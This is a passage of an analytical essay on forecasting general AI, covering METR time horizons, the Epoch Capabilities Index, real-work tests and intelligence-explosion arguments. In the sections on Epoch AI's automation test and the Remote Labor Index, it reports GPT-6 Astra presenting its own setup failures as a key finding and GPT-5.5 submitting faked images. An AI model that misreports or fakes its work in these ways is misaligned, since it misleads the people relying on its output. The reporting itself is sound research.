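| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

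The horizon doubled about 14 times in the seven years from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6. The individual figures are rough. For example, GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on METR's second set of tasks than on its first, though the model was the same.

The uncertainty grows with the horizon because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When a model solves most of the long tasks, few harder ones remain for estimating where its success rate falls to 50%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

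Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

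### How firm the doubling time is

The horizon's doubling time depends on the period measured. On the January tasks, it was 196 days (about seven months) for the trend from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. On the older tasks, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 110 days, which is between METR's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

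Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. If METR's professionals were all twice as slow as a typical expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

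The trend could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. Their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so the recent horizons would be too low compared with the early ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Whether equal steps on the chart are equal

On METR's chart every doubling takes up the same vertical distance, which suggests that each one is an equal advance. In October 2026 the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that line with a flexible curve f, which can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others:

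$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

They fitted the curve to some families of tasks and tested its predictions on others. It predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so for AI systems a half-hour task in METR's set is hardly more difficult than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

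This mainly affects the GPT-4 generation, whose horizons fell in or near the flat stretch. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's underlying ability α instead of its horizon and rescaled it, the points were almost identical to METR's. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

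Nguyen and Fithian's criticism is more serious for projections. They see no reason to assume that the same pattern will continue for tasks longer than the current maximum of 30 hours. Difficulty might level off again, perhaps because a month-long project is largely a series of day-long ones. It might also rise sharply if long projects depend on decisions whose consequences appear only weeks later. We can't tell which will happen from a straight line fitted to shorter tasks.

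Outside software, how long a task takes people may be a poor predictor of whether AI succeeds at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant work. In mathematics, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found time horizons useful for comparing models on a set of programming puzzles but cautioned that they summarize one benchmark. These horizons depend on which people and tasks are chosen.

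### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids relying on one set of tasks by joining many benchmarks on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 4 and the model's capability is half a unit above the difficulty, the model scores 88%.

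A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores. This method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' scores link their tests, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and found that the best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year.

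The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 to every C and D, or if we double every C and D and halve every a. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one old benchmark to zero and its slope to one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes the public index's different convention, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

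No number on either scale marks general AI. The hardest benchmarks in the collection cover only what people have thought of testing and found a way to score. If no benchmark measures whether a model can learn a job over several months, the index can rise indefinitely without showing whether any model can. A single number also leaves out how a model's abilities vary between kinds of task. Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

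Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, raises a deeper objection, that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size. Benchmark results can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. The index's own formula illustrates his point, because one can rewrite it with A = e^C and B = e^D:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}=\frac{A^{a}}{A^{a}+B^{a}}$$

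The C and A scales give the same score for every model on every benchmark, so scores can't be evidence for one scale over the other. If C rises by a steady 0.55 a year, A grows by 73% a year, so the same progress is a straight line on the C scale and an exponential curve on the A scale.

Ho and colleagues gave their scale a more concrete meaning by comparing it with METR's horizons. The two were closely related, and this formula converted one to the other:

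$$t_{50}=e^{3.69\,C-4.58}\ \text{minutes}$$

Extending the trend gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. The corresponding time horizon was estimated at 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, apparently counting all 24 hours of each day. Converting the index to a time horizon makes it easier to interpret, but the forecast then also depends on how well time horizons describe very long tasks.

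### A worked projection

Someone who wants a date for general AI can extend METR's trend directly. If the horizon is now H, the target is G and each doubling takes d months, the wait is

$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{G}{H}$$

If H was 16 hours in May 2026, when METR issued its warning, and G is 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, then G is 125 times H, or almost exactly seven doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, all seven take 25 months and end in June 2028, while at seven months each they take 49 months and end in June 2030.

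The calculation assumes that the starting horizon is right, that a 50% success rate is enough, and that other cognitive work is about as easy for AI as METR's software tasks. The next table shows how much the wait changes if one of these assumptions is wrong or the target is different. The figures for 80% and 99% success use GPT-5's curve and assume that the gap between its horizons at different success rates stays the same.

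| Change to the calculation | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| The true starting horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 4 months later | 8 months later |
| The target requires 80% success | 9 months later | 17 months later |
| The target requires 99% success | 29 months later | 57 months later |
| The horizon for other work is 100 times shorter | 24 months later | 47 months later |
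| The target is one month of work | 13 months earlier | 25 months earlier |
| The target is ten years of work | 12 months later | 23 months later |

Because growth is exponential, even a large error moves the projected date relatively little. A target ten times as long delays it by only one or two years, which helps explain why people who disagree about the details can agree that general AI is near. Several errors together can move it further. If general AI needs 80% success in fields where horizons are 100 times shorter, the two dates move to early 2031 and late 2035.

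The 99% row is only illustrative, because METR does not have enough short tasks to measure that horizon accurately, but it points to a real problem with reliability. Many employers would not keep someone who failed one task in five, and GPT-5's 99% horizon on its original curve was about half a minute.

Time horizons could plausibly differ a hundredfold between fields. METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that extrapolated horizons already far exceed the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from their own work.

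The projection also assumes that the doubling time will stay constant and that how long a task takes humans will keep predicting its difficulty, even for tasks far longer than any METR has measured. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that the second assumption can fail even for tasks of a few minutes.

The most important assumption is that some time horizon amounts to general AI, though none of the usual definitions mentions one. A reasonable argument for the connection is that a person who completes a year-long project has to plan, correct mistakes and learn from earlier stages. A model that could do the same would probably have overcome much of the weakness in long-term memory that critics consider fundamental. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, planners who expect general AI to take a long time should reconsider.

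It is unclear whether a long time horizon is sufficient or even necessary for general AI. A system might write a year's worth of software from a precise specification and still be unable to judge whether anyone needs it. Much office work consists of tasks that take hours or days, so a system with a much shorter horizon might do most of it if it could also handle incomplete instructions and work with colleagues. Seven doublings would extend the horizon to a 2,000-hour software task, but nobody has shown how close such a system would be to general AI.

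### Tasks that require judgment

METR's November update included tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the staff considered none of these tests useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

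These tasks are closer to a researcher's work than most of METR's older ones, since a researcher has to choose a worthwhile question before trying to answer it. Developers also find it harder to train models for them, because a program can't easily reward a good research question when even experts may not recognize one until years later.

Models are nevertheless improving at this kind of work. METR had rated the test designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can pass METR's bar without being worth using. Two tasks are too few to establish a rate of progress, and people have to grade every answer. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

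This is a serious gap in the evidence for premise (4). Under the stricter definitions, general AI cannot arrive until the slowest necessary ability does. METR's trend tracks abilities that developers can train and test automatically, which are probably among the fastest to improve. If judgment is only a year or two behind, the projection is slightly early. If judgment improves much more slowly, it will fall further behind as horizons grow, and further doublings on software tasks will not show when it will catch up.

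### Three curves that fit the past

Even for software, several curves fit the past about equally well. In exponential growth the doubling time is constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each is a fraction q shorter, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

$$d+d(1-q)+d(1-q)^2+\dots=\frac{d}{q}$$

With a first doubling of 3.6 months and q at 6%, the horizon would become infinite after 60 months. An infinite horizon is less absurd than it sounds, because it would mean only that success no longer fell as tasks got longer. The third possibility is growth that levels off at a ceiling K:

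$$H(t)=\frac{K}{1+(K/H_0-1)\,2^{-t/d}}$$

H₀ is the starting horizon. In the next table, each curve starts at 16 hours with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and the third has a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

| Curve | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 161 hours | 1,600 hours | 25 months |
| Each doubling 6% shorter | 195 hours | 4,900 hours | 21 months |
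| Levelling off at 1,000 hours | 141 hours | 620 hours | Never |

At a horizon of 16 hours, the curve with a ceiling is growing only 1.6% more slowly than the exponential one, a difference too small for any current measurement to detect. Even a year later, the horizons projected by the three curves would differ by less than a factor of 1.5, while the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12. The curves separate clearly only in the second year, after a forecast would have been most useful.

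METR prefers the exponential curve, having found in March 2025 that it fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a type of faster-than-exponential curve). It rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the chart, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

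The shorter doubling times since 2024 have revived the argument that progress is accelerating. A trend in which each doubling takes 6% less time than the one before would fit both the seven years from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6 and the recent pace. A single change from a slower exponential to a faster one would fit about as well, and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 could have caused it.

Some evidence also counts against the most dramatic claims of acceleration. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* pointed out in August 2025 that the faster-than-exponential curve in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, succeeded only half the time on tasks of about five hours, so its 80% horizon was well short of four hours.

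In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist used Epoch AI's index to argue that recent accelerations in AI progress were one-off changes. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but neither company sped up twice. METR estimated Anthropic's recent acceleration at 1.9-fold, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, and its progress need not keep accelerating.

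Other measures give conflicting results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. Prediction error, the quantity that scaling laws describe, shows a much sharper speed-up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the error of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

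The capability indexes show no such break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. A model might then predict code much better without gaining as much on tests where it can reason at length. Until researchers understand why the measures disagree, anyone can argue for either steady or accelerating progress by choosing which measure to cite.

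Knowing what drives the trend is therefore more useful than studying its shape more closely. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. The November update shows no clear sign of this yet, with some abilities still improving exponentially. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it would probably reach limits on electric power and spending around the end of the decade. The fast projection reaches 2,000 hours in 2028, before those limits are likely to slow progress. The slower projection extends into the period when they may slow it, and so do both projections once adjusted for higher reliability and for fields where AI is further behind.

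## Test results compared with performance in real work

Projections of METR's trend assume that success on test tasks indicates how well a model would do in a job. Premise (4), that AI will soon cover the remaining distance, depends on the same assumption, because most of the evidence for rapid progress comes from tests, while general AI would have to do people's actual work.

### How tests differ from jobs

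METR's tasks are self-contained, come with complete instructions and are scored automatically, and METR describes them as "cleaner" than paid work. Most jobs involve other people, draw on earlier conversations and have standards that no program can apply.

The scoring method alone makes a large difference to results. In August 2025 METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that reviewers examined was ready to use as is. Common faults included missing documentation and too few tests. In a larger METR study, published in March 2026, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed a popular benchmark's tests.

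Background knowledge also affects how long real work takes. METR's original time-horizon study found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. An agent that only matches the contractors is therefore much less useful to an organization than its time horizon suggests.

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* argues that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or higher, rather than the 50% usually used to measure time horizons. GPT-5's horizon is just over two hours at 50% success, but on the same curve it would be under four minutes at 95%.

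In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his job over to AI, and the AI failed every task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger version of the experiment, in which they gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. The score is the share of requirements that the work meets, judged by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees.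 A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top in October with 65% each, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of their work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart.

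*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results for newer models in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This 17-point gap suggests that the index doesn't measure something important about work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

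The complete lack of passes makes AI look further from doing these tasks than it may be. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one with the same probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting them all is

$$p^{10}$$

The chance of complete success is about 1% when p is 65%, 14% when p is 82% and 60% when p is 95%. A model can therefore improve steadily for a long time with almost no complete successes, then begin to succeed often. Real requirements are not independent, however. Hong and colleagues also warn that the models may be meeting the easier ones first, so the last few could take much longer.

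The list of tasks also changes as AI improves. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the organization now partly automates that step. A list that drops tasks once AI can do them will always make AI look poor at the job. Epoch AI's work is also unusual, so the results may not apply to a bank or a law firm.

### Freelance projects and other professional tasks

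The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by freelancers on the website Upwork. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the projects span 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and were worth over $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

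| System | When reported | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | First half of 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |

The best score rose more than sixfold in about eight months, but better models were only one cause. In the July tests, a second agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other two. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects, but even if it had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

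At a 16.1% success rate, Fable 5 needs about six attempts for each acceptable result. If every attempt used the full $150, an accepted project would cost about $930, while the average project was worth $600. Someone would also have to find the good result among the bad ones. AI cannot yet do this reliably. Automated judges rated GPT-5.5's success almost three times too high. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images that a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape.

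How long a project took a person was a poor predictor of whether AI could do it, which is further evidence against applying time horizons from software to other work. The July scores are already out of date, however. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) singles out Fable 5.2's gain on the Remote Labor Index as large and important, and considers it enough to show that the model can do things that were previously impossible.

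The research company SemiAnalysis has a harder test, GDPx, with 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that the best score rose from 12% when the test was released on November 1 to 19.3%, by GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of the month. Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking tasks in biology and cybersecurity. SemiAnalysis chose fields in which frontier models would be most valuable and made the tasks hard enough to distinguish between future models, so a low score is weak evidence about ordinary office work.

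### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also count how often their own staff's requests succeed. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of its researchers' coding sessions and estimate how long a person would have needed for the work. Success rates had risen since January, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention.

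OpenAI published a second report in November, with estimates of how often agents succeeded without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures in the first two rows of the table below. The other two rows come from applying METR's formula to those figures, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

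| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough, especially the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, within the range of METR's estimates, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the models.

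The kind of task affected success even more than its length did. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing code to run and serve models.

Naam compares such company data with horizons estimated from benchmarks. He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to a METR-style horizon and divides it by the horizon in the company's own work. At 80% success, the ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document describing the model and its tests. The forecasts in the AI 2027 scenario are 111 and 114 times the company figures. For the best models of September 1, the benchmark method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that the companies'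 own 80% horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes.

One of the three replies Naam records is that the index may be the wrong measure. In Ho and colleagues' formula, one extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so the index would have to overstate a model's capability by nearly the whole difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to account for a ratio of 33. An error that large is unlikely, but the formula may be inaccurate for horizons much longer than those used to fit it.

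Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies understate what the best AI can do. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data. Such a lead might help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best models available, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's results with the horizon expected of its own models.

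The reply about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers may ask for things that no agent could do, for instance because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. If a fraction q of tasks is impossible, the observed success rate on tasks of length t is

$$s(t)=(1-q)\,p(t)$$

where p is the success rate on the possible ones. With 10% of tasks impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, this makes the 80% horizon 2.4 times shorter. With 19% impossible it becomes about 40 times shorter, enough to account for Naam's whole gap, and with more than 20% no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. Nobody has published the true fraction.

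Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less. Even if 19% of tasks were impossible, that would shorten the horizon by less than half. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon in October was 2.2 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from background knowledge. METR measures tasks by how long they take newcomers, whereas an estimate for OpenAI's researchers may assume they already know the code.

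Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what companies can reliably delegate. This does not by itself mean that general AI is far away. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's recent pace of progress and 35 months at its slower one. But the delay would be that short only if reliability in real work improved as fast as test scores, and Naam finds that at 80% success the gap between OpenAI's data and the forecasts has been growing.

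### How much AI speeds up programmers

An agent that fails half the time can still save its user time, so in early 2025 METR tested directly whether AI made developers faster. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting its code.

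In February 2026, METR published results from a second experiment, which used newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true time saving was probably larger, because many developers had kept tasks out of the experiment that they did not want to do without AI. Their reluctance is some evidence that the tools had become useful, but it also made the comparison unreliable. Models have improved so much since then that neither result is a good estimate for late 2026.

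The first trial is still a reason to be wary of users' impressions, because the developers in it were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. The Rundown AI reports a survey of 101 people at OpenAI in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests that they value the agents highly, but it doesn't measure how much research the agents get done.

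Large rewrites of existing software are better evidence that AI can save a lot of work. Jarred Sumner said in July 2026 that one engineer supervising Claude had converted Bun, a tool of about 535,000 lines of code for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reported in November that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

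Both projects produced software for real use, so they show that AI can succeed at programming outside tests. However, a rewrite is unusually similar to a test. The old program defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run the same inputs through both and compare the results. They can also divide the work into many pieces. A team designing a new product has no old program to compare it with, and may not find out for months whether customers want it.

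### Productivity statistics and AI as normal technology

If AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. That month, the economist Jason Furman described the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

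Even a fairly large effect would be hard to see in national statistics, though. Suppose AI reduces the time needed for a tenth of all work by 20%. The same output then takes 2% fewer hours, so output per hour rises by about 2%. Spread over four years, this adds half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations. The figures are hard to reconcile with AI already replacing workers on a vast scale, but they are consistent with AI being very useful in software and a few other fields.

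In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to affect the economy slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and the slower process in which people and organizations adopt those products and change how they work. A better model speeds up only part of this sequence. Hospitals still need evidence that a product is safe, and firms have to redesign jobs around it, as factories had to be redesigned to benefit fully from electric motors.

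Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards useful products. AI passed the bar exam early, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working time directing and checking AI.

The usual reply is that slow adoption is weak evidence about ability. For example, a hospital may refuse to use an excellent diagnostic system because of liability law.

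Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in December 2025 that firms' need to reorganize does not adequately explain why AI is little used outside programming. Firms regularly hire people without redesigning themselves, because new employees learn how the firm works. AI that could do the same would spread very quickly, so he takes its limited use as a sign that it lacks necessary abilities. His argument is strongest for systems meant to replace remote workers, and weaker where the law requires a licensed person or customers insist on dealing with a human.

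Most firms have already adopted AI, at least in the sense of trying it. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put adoption among enterprises at 88% and found that agents still failed about a third of attempts on structured benchmarks. AI's effect is limited by how much work firms can give it.

The Remote Labor Index helps separate ability from adoption because its reviewers judge only the finished work. No client has to change a contract, retrain staff or trust an unfamiliar supplier. In July the best system failed on more than four projects in five, so ability was the main obstacle on this kind of work. Mertens and Thompson project that if recent trends persist, language models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 80% to 95% of the time by 2029. They expect near-perfect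 success to take several more years, and adoption could take substantially longer.

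## AI research done by AI and the step to superintelligence

Slow adoption matters least inside the companies that build AI, because they can use a new model before anyone outside has seen it. They use it for much of their AI research. Premise (5) is that AI capable of doing AI research would soon lead to superintelligence. Data from these companies have recently made part of this premise testable.

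### The intelligence explosion argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

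The weak point in the argument that AI research done by AI will lead to superintelligence is the assumption that large improvements will keep repeating. A machine may be better than people at designing AI and still be unable to design anything much better than itself. If it builds a successor that is 10% more capable, and each later gain is half the size of the one before, the total improvement is only about 21%, no matter how many successors follow.

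In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument with separate premises. He used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

- There will be human-level AI.
- If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.

Therefore there will be AI++.

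Chalmers allowed for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. By "soon" he meant within decades. People who assert premise (5) today usually mean within a few years, so their argument could fail even if his is sound.

Chalmers's step from human-level AI to AI+ assumed that people would build AI by a method they could extend, such as machine learning. AlphaZero fits this assumption, since its training continued well past the level of the best human players. The step from AI+ to AI++ needs two stronger assumptions. The first is that a system with more ability to build AI can build a successor with proportionately more of that ability. The second is that other cognitive abilities rise with it.

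The proofs and programs of 2026 are mainly evidence for Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI. They also suggest that machines can do parts of AI research, which consists largely of mathematics and programming. But evidence that a better AI researcher builds a proportionately better successor has to come from AI research itself, and even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not provide it.

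### The returns to research

A simple model makes the self-amplification assumption precise. Software quality doubles when the same result takes half as much compute, which lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and research speed rises in step with software quality. Then:

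1. To double software quality, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one did.
3. Research now goes twice as fast, which halves the time that this effort takes.

Each doubling therefore takes the following multiple of the time that the last one took:

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

If r is 1.25, the multiple is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, it is 2^(0.25), or about 1.19, and progress slows down. The table below assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

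| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

If r stays above 1, the model predicts infinite quality in a finite time, just under four years for r = 1.25. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before that point and produce an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where these frictions would begin to matter for AI research. Premise (5) depends mainly on how many doublings come before the slowdown.

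Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image recognition, with wide margins of error. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of about 1.2. At the low end each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the high end 0.6 times as long.

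The range is wide partly because the number of AI researchers and the compute available to them grew together, so their contributions are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured progress in algorithms came from larger scale. If so, the returns to research alone are lower than they appear. Past values of r may also be a poor guide to future ones, because r should fall as software approaches its physical limits.

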